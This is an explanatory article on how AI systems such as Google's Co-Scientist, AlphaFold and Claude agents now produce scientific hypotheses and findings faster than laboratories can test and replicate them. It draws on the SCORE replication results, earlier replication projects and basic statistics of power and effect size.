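# When AI Produces Scientific Findings Faster Than Laboratories Can Replicate Them

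## How scientific results are checked

Scientific claims earn trust when researchers test them in experiments, read one another's papers, reanalyse one another's data and repeat the work in other laboratories. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have sped up the making of claims much more than the checking of them. At Stanford University, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked how epigenomic changes (chemical changes that alter how cells use their genes) might contribute to scarring of the liver. They put the question to Co-Scientist, a Google system of AI agents that propose and rank hypotheses. Co-Scientist suggested three drug targets. To test them, the laboratory grew organoids, tiny clusters of human liver cells, from stem cells, added drugs on day 13 and measured the scarring from day 17 to day 25, in at least three separate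 batches. Faster software would not make the cells grow any faster. *Conjecture Machines* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that in another project, on antibiotic resistance, the same system returned five ranked explanations within two days.

### From hypothesis to finding

The claim "this drug reduces scarring in liver cells" begins as a *hypothesis*, a claim that nobody has tested yet. The *first test* is the first experiment or observation that could show the claim is wrong. If the claim passes and someone presents it as supported by evidence, it becomes a *finding*. A finding can come from a person or an AI system, and it can be false.

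The philosopher Karl Popper described science as a sequence of conjectures and refutations. One sound contrary observation can disprove a general claim that no number of agreeing observations could prove, so researchers should make bold conjectures and then try hard to refute them. Google DeepMind applies this idea to AI agents, arguing that they make conjectures easy to produce while refutations still depend on slow physical work.

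Experiments in biology also rarely refute a hypothesis conclusively. One of the three AI-suggested targets was DNMT1, an enzyme that maintains chemical marks on DNA. The drug used to block it did not reduce scarring, and it poisoned the cells. This is strong evidence against the drug as a treatment, but much weaker evidence against the idea that such marks contribute to scarring, because a gentler compound or a more complete model of the liver might have given a different result. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative, in contrast to mathematics, where checking a candidate solution can cost almost nothing.

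The other two targets did better. Drugs against both blocked scarring without harming the cells, and one of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer. Vorinostat could have appeared to work even if it were useless, and the experiment's controls address some of the ways that could happen. Guan and colleagues compared the treated organoids with healthy ones and with organoids that received only TGFβ, a signalling protein that triggers scarring. They also tested three drugs that had already worked in their system, because a failure there would have pointed to a problem with the set-up. They stained cell nuclei to count the cells, since a drug that kills the collagen-producing cells also lowers the scarring signal. They then measured the effect in two other ways, by sorting labelled cells from at least ten batches and by staining the tissue for collagen.

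Controls of this kind can catch a broken assay, a toxic drug that looks like a cure, or a quirk of one batch, but not a fault that every arm of the experiment shares. The paper acknowledges that all the organoids lacked immune cells, which play an important part in many liver diseases. Comparing the organoids with one another could not have shown what difference that made.

### Chance, effect size and power

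Chance can affect a result even when an experiment has good controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scarred organoids average 100 points on a scarring scale, and that about two thirds of them fall within 20 points of that average. A drug truly lowers the average by 10 points. The size of that difference is called the *effect size*. If a laboratory compares ten treated organoids with ten untreated ones, the gap between the two averages will come partly from the drug and partly from which organoids happened to be in each group.

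To judge the gap, researchers calculate a *p-value*: the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing. By custom they call a result *statistically significant* when the p-value falls below a threshold, usually 0.05. A useless drug will still cross that line in about one test in twenty, and such a result is a *false positive*. A laboratory that screened 25 useless drugs, each once, should expect roughly one of them to appear to do something. (A p-value of 0.05 does not mean that the finding has a 5 percent chance of being false. That chance also depends on how many of the tested drugs really work.)

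The opposite mistake is to miss a real effect. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real effect. With ten organoids in each group, the test would detect the drug's real 10-point effect a little less than one time in five. Raising the power to 80 percent, a common target, takes about 64 organoids per group. These should come from several batches, because a problem with one batch can affect all the organoids in it.

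Low power also tends to inflate the effects an experiment detects. With ten organoids per group, the observed difference has to reach about 19 points to count as significant. So when the small experiment does detect the drug's effect, it reports an effect nearly twice the true size, or more. A careful repeat will tend to find a difference near the true 10 points, and the drug will seem to have weakened even though it hasn't changed. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, give this as one reason to expect somewhat smaller effects whenever researchers repeat only studies with positive results.

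The liver project makes two claims, and by these standards the evidence for them differs greatly. The first is that the effective drugs reduced collagen-rich tissue, for which the paper reports p-values below 0.001. The second is that the AI system chooses drug targets better than an expert. Drugs against two of the system's three targets worked. Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who helped design the project, picked two other targets from the literature, and drugs against them did nothing for the scarring. Google DeepMind presents this as a win for the system. But two hits can fall among five targets in ten ways, and in three of them both hits are on the system's list, so luck alone would produce this outcome 30 percent of the time. Even three hits against zero would have had a p-value of 0.1, so a comparison of only five targets could not have shown that the system chooses better.

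### Checks after the experiment

Before a journal publishes a paper, it normally sends the manuscript to a few specialists for peer review. They may notice a missing control, an unsuitable statistical test, or a conclusion about patients based only on organoids, but they seldom rerun experiments or analyses. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) notes that even sceptical readers ordinarily assume that a paper reports its numbers accurately. Reviewers also rely on signs of care, such as clear writing, which AI has made easy to produce. Google DeepMind reports that scientists are using AI to write more and more papers and grant applications, and that good prose no longer distinguishes strong work from weak.

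Researchers use the names of the later checks inconsistently. Some say "reproducibility" where others say "replicability", and some well-known "reproducibility projects" collected new data. *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), from the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes openness in research, distinguishes three activities by what changes between the original work and the check.

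In a *reproduction*, someone reruns the original analysis on the original data to see whether the results match. This catches coding mistakes, transcription errors and bad record keeping. It needs no laboratory, only the data and preferably the code, but these are often missing. Miske and colleagues could obtain the original data for only 24 percent of 600 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. The liver paper does better than most of these because its gene-activity data are in a public archive. However, its data statement does not mention the microscope images used for the main scarring measurements. An outsider using only the archive could recheck much of the paper's account of how the drugs act, but could not recompute how much they reduced the scarring signal.

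A successful reproduction shows that the arithmetic was right. If someone swapped two labels in the laboratory before the data reached the computer, rerunning the analysis will give the same wrong answer every time.

A result is *robust* if it holds up under other reasonable analyses of the same data. To turn thousands of organoid images into one number, researchers have to decide where an organoid ends, which images are too blurred to use and how to adjust for differences between batches. The result may depend on one of these choices even if each is defensible. Guan and colleagues guarded against part of this themselves, for example by testing changes in the mix of cell types with two different statistical methods. Outside analysts provide a harder test because they have no attachment to the first answer. In a large programme on the social and behavioural sciences, at least five independent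 analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), about three quarters of the reanalyses led to the original conclusion, though far fewer gave nearly the same effect size.

Neither exercise can distinguish a real effect from chance, because both reuse the original data. That requires a *replication*, a test of the earlier finding with new, independent data. Another laboratory would grow its own organoids, preferably from different stem cells, add TGFβ and vorinostat, and measure the scarring. A replication can expose a false positive, a contaminated reagent, a habit peculiar to one laboratory, or invented data. It also brings in people with no stake in the answer, which is useful here because more than half of the people who wrote the liver paper work for Alphabet,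 Google's parent company, although none of them generated the experimental data. A replication takes time, however, because the second laboratory has to wait for its cells to grow, just as the first did.

*Evaluation of replication success* lists several common criteria for deciding whether a replication has succeeded. One requires a significant result in the same direction as the original, another requires only the same direction, and a third requires the original effect size to fall within the replication's margin of error. These criteria can give different results for the same pair of studies. When Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria to one set of replications, the success rate ranged from 29 to 75 percent. A small replication may also miss a true effect because it lacks statistical power, so its failure is weak evidence against the original finding.

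A replication that closely copies the original experiment also has the same limitations. Ten laboratories could confirm that vorinostat reduces scarring in organoids without immune cells, but the drug might still fail in patients, who do have immune cells.

That kind of failure usually comes to light, if at all, in later work that depends on the finding. A clinical trial of vorinostat for liver scarring would indirectly test the organoid result along with the trial's other assumptions. Such work produces new physical data and tests the claim where it matters most, but it is slow and its results are hard to interpret. Guan and colleagues note that many drugs for liver scarring looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in trials, some because they were unsafe and some because they did not work. A failed trial could mean that the organoid finding was false, that it was true of organoids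 but little else, or that the dose was wrong. A finding that nobody builds on never faces this check, which is one reason researchers disagree about how well science corrects itself without dedicated replications.

### Two different shortages

People who complain about a "validation bottleneck" tend to conflate the shortage of first tests of hypotheses with the shortage of replications of reported results.

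Recent evidence on AI mostly concerns first tests of hypotheses. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, and found that bottlenecks were moving towards physical experiments and validation. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, by Hall, reports that 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had shifted to later stages of research over the past two years. The researchers recruited respondents through online panels, which may have drawn in too many frequent AI users, so the percentages are a rough guide to science as a whole. The liver project had the same bottleneck within one laboratory. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that experts picked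 three of the system's top-ranked hypotheses for testing, so people had already narrowed the list before any drug was tested on cells.

Replications were scarce before AI systems began producing findings. *An international consensus on core reproducibility items in research* calls replication studies scarce, and in large projects that attempted them, around half of the original findings have often failed to replicate. Scientists treat unreplicated findings as known in reviews, grant applications and trial designs, so false findings can mislead them. An untested hypothesis can cause delay, because a useful drug may sit unnoticed on a list, but it misleads nobody as long as everyone treats it as a guess.

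AI produces more hypotheses that wait to be tested. It also speeds up analysis and writing, which adds to the published results that wait to be replicated. Some findings involve no new experiment, such as a pattern an agent reports after searching an existing dataset. These findings next need to be checked against independent data.

AI can also do some of the checking. Reproductions and robustness tests run on computers, so an agent could do many of them when researchers share their data. Google DeepMind suggests also trying agents on parts of peer review, such as spotting errors. But AI adds some checking too, because it sometimes makes things up. Codreanu told Hall that 46 percent of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time reviewing its output. This review can catch a made-up reference or a faulty calculation before an experiment begins, but it can't show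 whether a drug works.

First tests and replications of claims about the physical world use the same benches, technicians and budgets. More first tests also mean more findings to replicate. When the Stanford laboratory tested its three AI-suggested targets, it cleared three from the list awaiting a first test but added two findings to the list awaiting replication.

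## How often published findings fail to replicate

Nobody will know whether the two liver findings replicate until another laboratory repeats the work. But large teams have repeated other published studies in batches and counted how many findings replicated. People produced nearly all of those findings at human speed, so their counts give a baseline for judging what happens when AI adds to the volume.

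The largest batch of replications comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding in 2019. DARPA wanted software that could rate how trustworthy a claim is, and the developers needed real replication results to test it against. Tyner and colleagues produced these results by repeating studies from across the social and behavioural sciences.

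### The SCORE replications

SCORE began with a random sample of 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, and its organisers made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Selection after that was no longer random, because each paper needed a team with the right expertise, money and time. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164, testing 274 claims. Psychology made up 24 percent of the original sample but 35 percent of the completed papers, while the shares of education and political science fell. Studies that were cheap to repeat were more likely to be included, and nobody knows whether they are more or less reliable than expensive ones.

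The teams tested only positive results, usually ones with a p-value below 0.05. They used the original materials where they could get them. Before starting, each team submitted its plan to independent reviewers and to an original author, if one was willing. The teams collected new data for 98 papers. For the other 66, they found existing data that the original authors had not used. The median sample size was 206 in the original studies and 545 in the replications. If the original effect sizes were right, the typical replication had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting the effect.

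Tyner and colleagues' main criterion for a successful replication was a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that criterion, 151 of the 274 claims replicated (55.1 percent). Because some papers supplied many claims, the study also calculated results with every paper weighted equally, so each claim in a three-claim paper counted as a third. With this weighting, 49.3 percent of papers replicated, 40.4 percent showed no significant effect, and 9.7 percent showed a significant effect that went against the original.

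The effects were also smaller in the replications. The study converts most of them to Pearson's r, a measure of how closely two quantities move together, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The median r was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other, so the typical share fell from about 6 percent to about 1 percent. A school or health service might act on an effect of the original size but ignore one of the size seen in the replications.

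The share of papers that replicated ranged from 42.5 percent in economics to 63.1 percent in education. However, teams completed replications for only 13 education papers, and differences of this size between fields could easily arise by chance.

Five of the study's thirteen criteria show how much the overall rate depends on the definition of success:

| Criterion | The replication succeeds if | Papers that pass |
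|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | the original and new data, combined, show a significant effect | 75% |
| Small telescopes | it does not rule out an effect that the original study had a one-in-three chance of detecting | 69% |
| Significance | it finds a significant effect with the same pattern | 49% |
| Original's interval | its estimate falls within the original's margin of error | 39% |
| Replication's interval | the original estimate falls within the replication's margin of error | 29% |

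The first criterion is lenient because it reuses the original data, which all gave positive results. The last is strict because a large replication has a narrow margin of error and fails if its effect is clearly larger or smaller than the original.

### What one failed replication can settle

A replication can pass one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose, using numbers typical of SCORE, that an original study of 206 people found a correlation of 0.25 and a replication with 545 people found 0.10. The replication succeeds by the usual rule because its result is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. But it fails the strictest criterion because its margin of error, which runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, excludes 0.25.

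López-Nicolás (2026) examined how well such criteria perform with data like SCORE's and concluded that at typical sample sizes they cannot reliably show whether a replication succeeded. One original study and one replication often contain too little information to tell.

The 99.6 percent power figure assumes that the original effect size was right. If the true correlation is only 0.10, a replication with 545 people will miss it about 35 percent of the time. If there is no effect, the replication will fail to confirm the original finding 97.5 percent of the time. A failure is therefore a little less than three times as likely when there is no effect as when there is a small one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should still give the small effect about a 27 percent chance after the replication fails. To cut the risk of missing a correlation of 0.10 to 10 percent, the team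 would need about 1,050 people. A failure with 545 people would still be nearly decisive evidence against the original correlation of 0.25, because a study of that size would almost never miss an effect that large.

A failed replication therefore need not mean that the original finding was false, as people who defend such findings often point out. López-Nicolás's reanalysis gives them some support. It combined each original study with its replication, using methods designed to correct for inflated original results. It rejected "no effect" in 59.2 to 81.3 percent of pairs, depending on the method, whereas about half count as replicated by the usual rule. The combined estimates, however, were much closer to the replications than to the originals, so many of the findings that failed to replicate may be real but considerably weaker than first reported.

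Defenders also argue that the second study may have tested something different. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that showed participants Barack Obama. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, depending on how it interprets the original claim. The replications that found a significant effect in the opposite direction suggest that such differences sometimes matter. If none of the 164 papers had described a real effect, chance alone should have produced about 4 such results, but the teams found about 16. Either some effects reverse in new settings, or the original study or its replication contained an error.

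Differences in setting are a less convincing explanation for the failures as a whole. They should strengthen some effects and weaken others, but in 80 percent of papers the effect was smaller in the replication. Inflated effects in the original papers explain this better. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the teams repeated only positive results. But this choice excluded few results, since about 90 percent of the claims in the 200 papers they catalogued in full were already statistically significant. Most of the filtering must have happened earlier, when researchers decided what to write up and journals decided what to print. A finding that holds only under conditions nobody has identified may be true where it was first observed, but other researchers can't safely build on it.

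A successful replication doesn't prove the original right either, because both studies may share a flaw. The 49 percent figure is roughly the chance that a positive result from these journals will pass one careful repeat, not the share of published findings that are true. Estimating the share that are false requires further assumptions, including how many of the tested hypotheses were true.

### Earlier replication projects

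SCORE's result fits the results of a decade of smaller projects. In a 2012 article in *Nature*, Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported that scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen had tried to confirm 53 landmark papers in cancer research and had succeeded with 6. This is the lowest of the well-known replication rates and one of the hardest to assess. The article did not name the papers, so outsiders could not tell which experiments had failed or how closely Amgen had followed the original methods.

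In 2011 the Open Science Collaboration began repeating studies from three leading psychology journals. Science in the Classroom's *Good science is reproducible science* describes how the group's 270 contributors asked the original authors for materials, had them review the replication plans, registered those plans publicly and archived the data. In 2015 the group reported on 100 replications of 98 studies. Nearly all the original studies had found significant effects, but only 36 percent of the replications did. By another measure, about two in five replications succeeded, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Psychology's Largest Replication Effort Reveals Low Rates of Reproducibility*.

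In SCORE, 49 percent of the psychology papers replicated. The rise from 36 percent in the earlier project may not reflect progress, because the two projects drew on different journals and chose their studies differently. *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (Villaseñor and Nax, 2026) compared 31 replication projects and found no overall trend towards better replicability. It also found signs that the projects may selectively report extreme replication rates, at least by one common criterion, so the replication literature may also have a publication bias.

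The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, is the closest of these projects to the liver experiments because it repeated laboratory work on cells and animals. Its organisers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed 50, from 23 papers. None of the papers described its methods fully enough for another laboratory to follow, and the team had to ask for key reagents, such as antibodies and cell lines, for 70 percent of the experiments. In the completed experiments, effects were on average 85 percent smaller than in the originals, and The New York Times (2026) reports that fewer than half of the results held up.

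A replication rate covers only the findings that somebody managed to retest, so the 143 unfinished experiments do not count as failed replications. They are not evidence for or against the original findings, but they show that a field can lose most of its chances to correct an error before anyone runs a test.

### Rerunning the original analysis

A reproduction reuses the original data, so it should be far easier to pass than a replication. SCORE's reproduction team could test 143 papers. Miske and colleagues rated 53.6 percent of them as precisely reproducible and 73.5 percent as at least approximately so, which for effect sizes meant within 15 percent of the published figure. Of the papers whose authors had provided both data and code, 77 percent reproduced precisely, compared with 11 percent of those for which analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census. Miske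 and colleagues could get the authors' data for about 54 percent of political science papers but only 3 percent of education papers.

These papers date from 2018 or earlier, and many journals have tightened their rules since. A recent project suggests that the problem is now smaller but persists. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research, recruited 67 teams to rerun the analyses in 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* that 58.2 percent of articles were fully reproducible from the authors' final dataset, the cleaned table on which they ran their statistics. Starting from the raw data, the teams could fully reproduce 28.4 percent of articles and could not reproduce 37.3 percent at all.

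To turn raw data into a final dataset, researchers drop participants, combine answers into scores and correct faulty entries. They often share only the final dataset. Raw data were fully available for 46.3 percent of the articles, and final datasets for 74.6 percent. A low score from raw data therefore more often means that outsiders could not retrace the work than that the work was wrong.

The teams found at least one coding error or reporting inconsistency in about 63 percent of the articles. Most of these were minor, but in about a quarter of all the articles at least one problem could have changed an estimate, its significance or its interpretation. Three quarters of the articles, 50 in all, included a study with a preregistration, a plan filed in advance to stop researchers from adjusting their methods to suit the results. Of these, 42 departed from the plan in some way, and 17 of those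 42 disclosed none of the changes.

The Center for Open Science reports that in SCORE's robustness tests, only 34 percent of independent reanalyses produced an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one, and 57 percent came within 0.2. About 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite effect. Much of the precision of a single published number may therefore come from choices that another competent analyst would have made differently.

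AI agents can now rerun analyses in bulk, but these checks are probably poor substitutes for replications. According to a summary by the Center for Open Science, Abatayo and colleagues found that SCORE's measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related to one another. Successfully rerunning an analysis is therefore weak evidence that an effect will appear in new data.

### How few findings anyone repeats

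All these rates come from findings that someone chose to check, and most findings are never checked. The best public list of checked findings is FLoRA, a database run by FORRT, a network that promotes open and reproducible research. It covers more than 4,700 original findings with a replication or reproduction on record, according to FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* More than 10 million studies and other scholarly publications come out each year, according to The New York Times. FLoRA's entire list, built from decades of research, therefore contains fewer than one finding for every 2,000 publications in a single year.

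This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. FORRT acknowledges that FLoRA is incomplete, many publications contain no finding that anyone could replicate, and laboratories sometimes repeat a result privately before building on it. Even so, the gap would still be large unless FLoRA were missing the great majority of replications.

SCORE allows a fairer comparison, because its organisers knew which papers they were sampling from. The Center for Open Science's *The SCORE Project* (2019) describes a plan to start from about 30,000 suitable papers published over ten years in chosen, prominent journals. Even with dedicated funding, the programme replicated claims from 164 papers, or about one in 180.

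Researchers have little reason to attempt replications on their own. A replication takes time and money that they could spend on original work, and it may be hard to publish. The New York Times describes how Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated an AI study and could not match its results, and how a journal then rejected her paper because it lacked novelty.

Even a famous finding can go decades without an independent replication. In 1976 archaeologists discovered an ancient camp at Monte Verde in Chile and dated it to about 14,500 years ago, much earlier than any previous evidence of people in the Americas. Almost 50 years passed before an independent team repeated the study. In March 2026 that team reported that people had lived there at some point between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original researchers dispute this, so the question remains open.

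### People, years and money

SCORE's history shows how long systematic checking can take. In February 2019 its organisers hoped to finish a first phase, with up to 300 replications or reproductions, by June 2020 and then repeat it. In January 2022 they were still recruiting analysts. That May, Errington and Tyner (2022) wrote in *Next Steps for the SCORE Project* that they expected to spend the next six months compiling the data and drafting reports. The main papers appeared in April 2026. By then the original studies were between 8 and 17 years old, and anyone who wanted to rely on them had probably already done so.

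The whole programme involved 865 researchers. The replication study alone has 292 authors, nearly two for every paper completed, and its contributors came from 31 countries. Much of the effort went into preparation, because someone had to find each claim in its paper and write it down precisely before anyone could test or score it. Errington and Tyner report that the team did this by hand for 7,066 claims.

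A replication probably cost tens of thousands of dollars, but the public figures do not support a more exact estimate. HigherGov, a database of US government awards, lists $6,758,088 from DARPA to the Center for Open Science for the period from February 2019 to March 2023. Dividing that sum by the 164 completed papers gives about $41,000 per paper, or about $25,000 for each of the 274 claims. These averages may be too high because the money also paid for reproductions, claim extraction and the programme's other groundwork, or too low because they leave out a second DARPA agreement that helped fund the work and any unpaid work by researchers.

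The payments to individual teams were much smaller. *Recruiting data analysts for replication and reproduction studies in social-behavioral sciences* (Nosek, 2022) listed SCORE's payments as $3,000 to $7,800 for a replication that used existing data and $100 to $4,800 for a reproduction. The Center for Open Science's later *Replicability Project* on health behaviour pays only $750 for each completed replication with existing data, and gave teams until 1 December 2026 to report. These payments seem to fall short of a full wage, so the supply of replications depends partly on goodwill. Reproductions require less goodwill. The Institute for Replication's *Games & Events* lists 85 one-day gatherings where teams rerun published analyses, and more than 3,000 researchers have taken part so far.

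The journals SCORE covered published roughly 3,000 suitable papers a year. Replicating one year's papers at $41,000 each would cost about $120 million. The full cost would be much higher, because SCORE's teams mostly took on studies they could repeat with the time and money they had.

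## How fast AI systems now produce findings

SCORE's teams needed about seven years to replicate 164 papers and publish the results. AI systems now produce new scientific claims within hours or days. How much checking a claim needs depends on whether it is a prediction, a hypothesis, an analysed result or a finished paper.

A *prediction* here means one answer, such as the shape of a particular protein, from a model that researchers have already tested on many similar questions. Biologists can check the model's past accuracy and run experiments only on the proteins that matter to them. A hypothesis about how antibiotic resistance spreads has no such record, so it needs its own test. When an agent reports a pattern in a DNA database, others can rerun the search before anyone collects new data. A finished paper may contain any of these, and reading it takes additional work.

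### How Co-Scientist generates hypotheses

Co-Scientist, the Google system behind the liver project, starts from a goal that a scientist types in ordinary language, along with any limits on the methods available. A supervising agent divides the work among several others, all built on Google's Gemini model. One searches the literature and simulates debates between scientists to produce first ideas. Another criticises them, using web searches to catch ideas that sound new but are implausible. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner from each, and a further agent rewrites the strongest ones. The rest group similar ideas and pass on the reasons hypotheses won or lost. The cycle repeats for as long as there is money for computing.

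The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A hypothesis gains points when it wins a comparison, and gains more for beating a highly rated rival. On the usual chess scale, a side with a 200-point lead should win about three contests in four. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system ran longer.

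A rising rating shows that the judge, which is also an AI model, increasingly prefers the newer hypotheses to the older ones. If the judge favours detailed, confident proposals, the agents can get higher ratings by writing that way. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems like this one, warns that debates, tournaments and AI reviewers usually amount to one model grading another. Co-Scientist's developers also caution that their Elo scores are not based on independent evidence of what is true.

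The developers asked human experts to compare Co-Scientist with three ordinary AI models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. But random ranks would average 2.5, and with only 11 goals a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Four AI judges, given a slightly larger set of goals, all ranked Co-Scientist first.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a much larger comparison, in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own recent papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, which gives more reason to doubt AI judges. Nobody had tested the ideas, so the scientists' ratings were opinions too. Still, a laboratory that relies on an AI ranking to choose its next experiment may choose quite differently from an expert.

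### Two days against most of a decade

The best-known evidence for Co-Scientist's speed comes from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His group studies stretches of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. The group spent most of a decade working out how one family of these stretches reaches so many different species. It had found, but not yet published, that the DNA attaches itself to the tails of different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria it can enter.

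In 2024 Penadés gave Co-Scientist the problem with little background information. Two days later it returned five explanations, with the answer his group had reached at the top. According to Google DeepMind, Penadés first suspected that someone had broken into his computer, and Google assured him that the system had not accessed his files.

The two periods cover different work. Penadés's group spent part of its decade doing the experiments that showed the explanation was right. Co-Scientist produced a hypothesis, and people could recognise it as correct only because the group had already done those experiments. A group that received the same list at the start would still have had to test the first explanation, and perhaps the other four. It might well have saved years by trying the right one first, as Google DeepMind suggests, but nobody can say how many.

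The case also has some of the weaknesses of any test against a known answer. The people who described the problem already knew the solution, and even a short description can hint at which details matter. Google chose to publicise this success, and one success cannot show how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right.

Google's work on leukaemia avoids the first problem, because nobody knew the answers in advance. It also shows how many candidates people have to discard before laboratory work can start. The developers gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which makes 78,200 pairings. For acute myeloid leukaemia, they showed cancer specialists the 30 top-ranked candidates. The specialists chose five for the laboratory, and three of those slowed the growth of cancer cells in a dish. In later rounds the team tested three less familiar drugs and seven combinations.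 The developers write that large-scale testing of such hypotheses was not feasible because the experiments take so much time and money.

The specialists' choices make it hard to credit the results to the system alone. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such results support only the claim that the system, guided by experts, produced candidates that then did well in cells. Nobody tested the other 25 of the 30 drugs on the list.

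Tools like this are spreading beyond a few partner laboratories. Google's *Gemini for Science* describes a hypothesis generator built around an "idea tournament" and a companion prototype that writes and scores thousands of variations of a computer model in parallel. Some AI systems also design physical things. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a 48-hour session in which AI models designed small proteins that bind to chosen targets, a job that has historically taken engineers months per target.

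### Predictions that outnumber experiments

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced the largest of these collections. Manyika (2026) reports in *Introductory Notes* that it contains more than 200 million predicted structures and has 3.3 million users. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of structures determined by experiment, holds roughly 250,000, or about one for every 800 predictions. Counted by distinct proteins, the gap is larger, because the archive often contains several structures of the same protein.

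Few of AlphaFold's predictions need their own experiment. AlphaFold attaches a confidence estimate to each part of a structure, so a biologist can see which regions to trust and which to measure. Co-Scientist's rankings of hypotheses offer no comparable guide. Google DeepMind says that getting AI systems to judge their own confidence in more open-ended scientific reasoning is still an unsolved problem.

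Crystals are harder to judge, because a crystal that looks stable in a calculation may be impossible to make. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported that GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, had found 2.2 million candidate structures for new inorganic crystals, of which about 380,000 were the most likely to be stable. Other laboratories had already made 736 of those 380,000, or about one in 500.

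Those laboratories were working independently of GNoME's list. The 736 matches show that some of the predicted crystals exist, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. That count is also three years old and almost certainly too low by now. Even so, a chemist who made one new crystal from the list every working day would need about 1,500 years to finish.

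### A search by 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that Claude agents had found an unfamiliar system of enzymes in the genetic code of viruses. About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or nearly 20,000 hours of agent time, according to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that one agent noticed repeated stretches of DNA simply by looking at the sequence. The repeats resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

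The claims in this announcement need very different checks. Anyone with the same databases can look for the repeats and the neighbouring enzyme genes, but finding out what the enzymes do requires making them and observing their activity. Their function was still unknown in early October, and it seems that no test published since then has settled it. That delay is short for the field. Researchers described the original CRISPR repeats in 1987 but did not show experimentally that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007.

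*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduces a research group that Anthropic formed in spring 2026. The group has its own laboratory for testing the hypotheses its agents produce. Anthropic says its scientists gave the agents only high-level direction.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, doubts this. Hunt reports that a team there had already made what Mestre calls "essentially the same finding", had not published it, and had shared its work with Claude. He does not allege deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If the two groups worked independently, the Copenhagen result would make it more likely that the pattern is real, but it would also mean that the 21 hours led to something people had already found.

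### Papers written with AI

*Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a global survey in which 58 percent of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37 percent in 2024. These figures do not show how many papers AI helped to write, because a scientist who uses AI to tidy one paragraph counts as a user.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) gives a rough estimate of AI use based on words, such as "delves", that suddenly became more common after chatbots arrived. By this estimate, authors used AI on at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, or about 200,000 papers a year. The real share was probably higher, because authors can delete the telltale words.

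AI may also help people publish more often. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) compared authors whose preprints showed signs of AI writing with similar authors whose preprints did not. The first group went on to post about a third more papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more in biology and the social sciences. AI may not account for the whole difference, because authors who adopt it may already have been planning a productive year. Some of the extra papers may also report results that AI did not produce and that would otherwise have gone unpublished. These still add to the findings awaiting replication.

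The mix of claims in print may also be changing. Evans reports that the AI models in the idea study never proposed, unprompted, that an effect does not exist, which human scientists do more freely. In a separate analysis of 39 million papers, claims of no effect became much rarer after ChatGPT's release. The timing does not prove that ChatGPT caused the decline. If AI is contributing, journals that already print mostly positive results will receive even fewer papers that correct those results.

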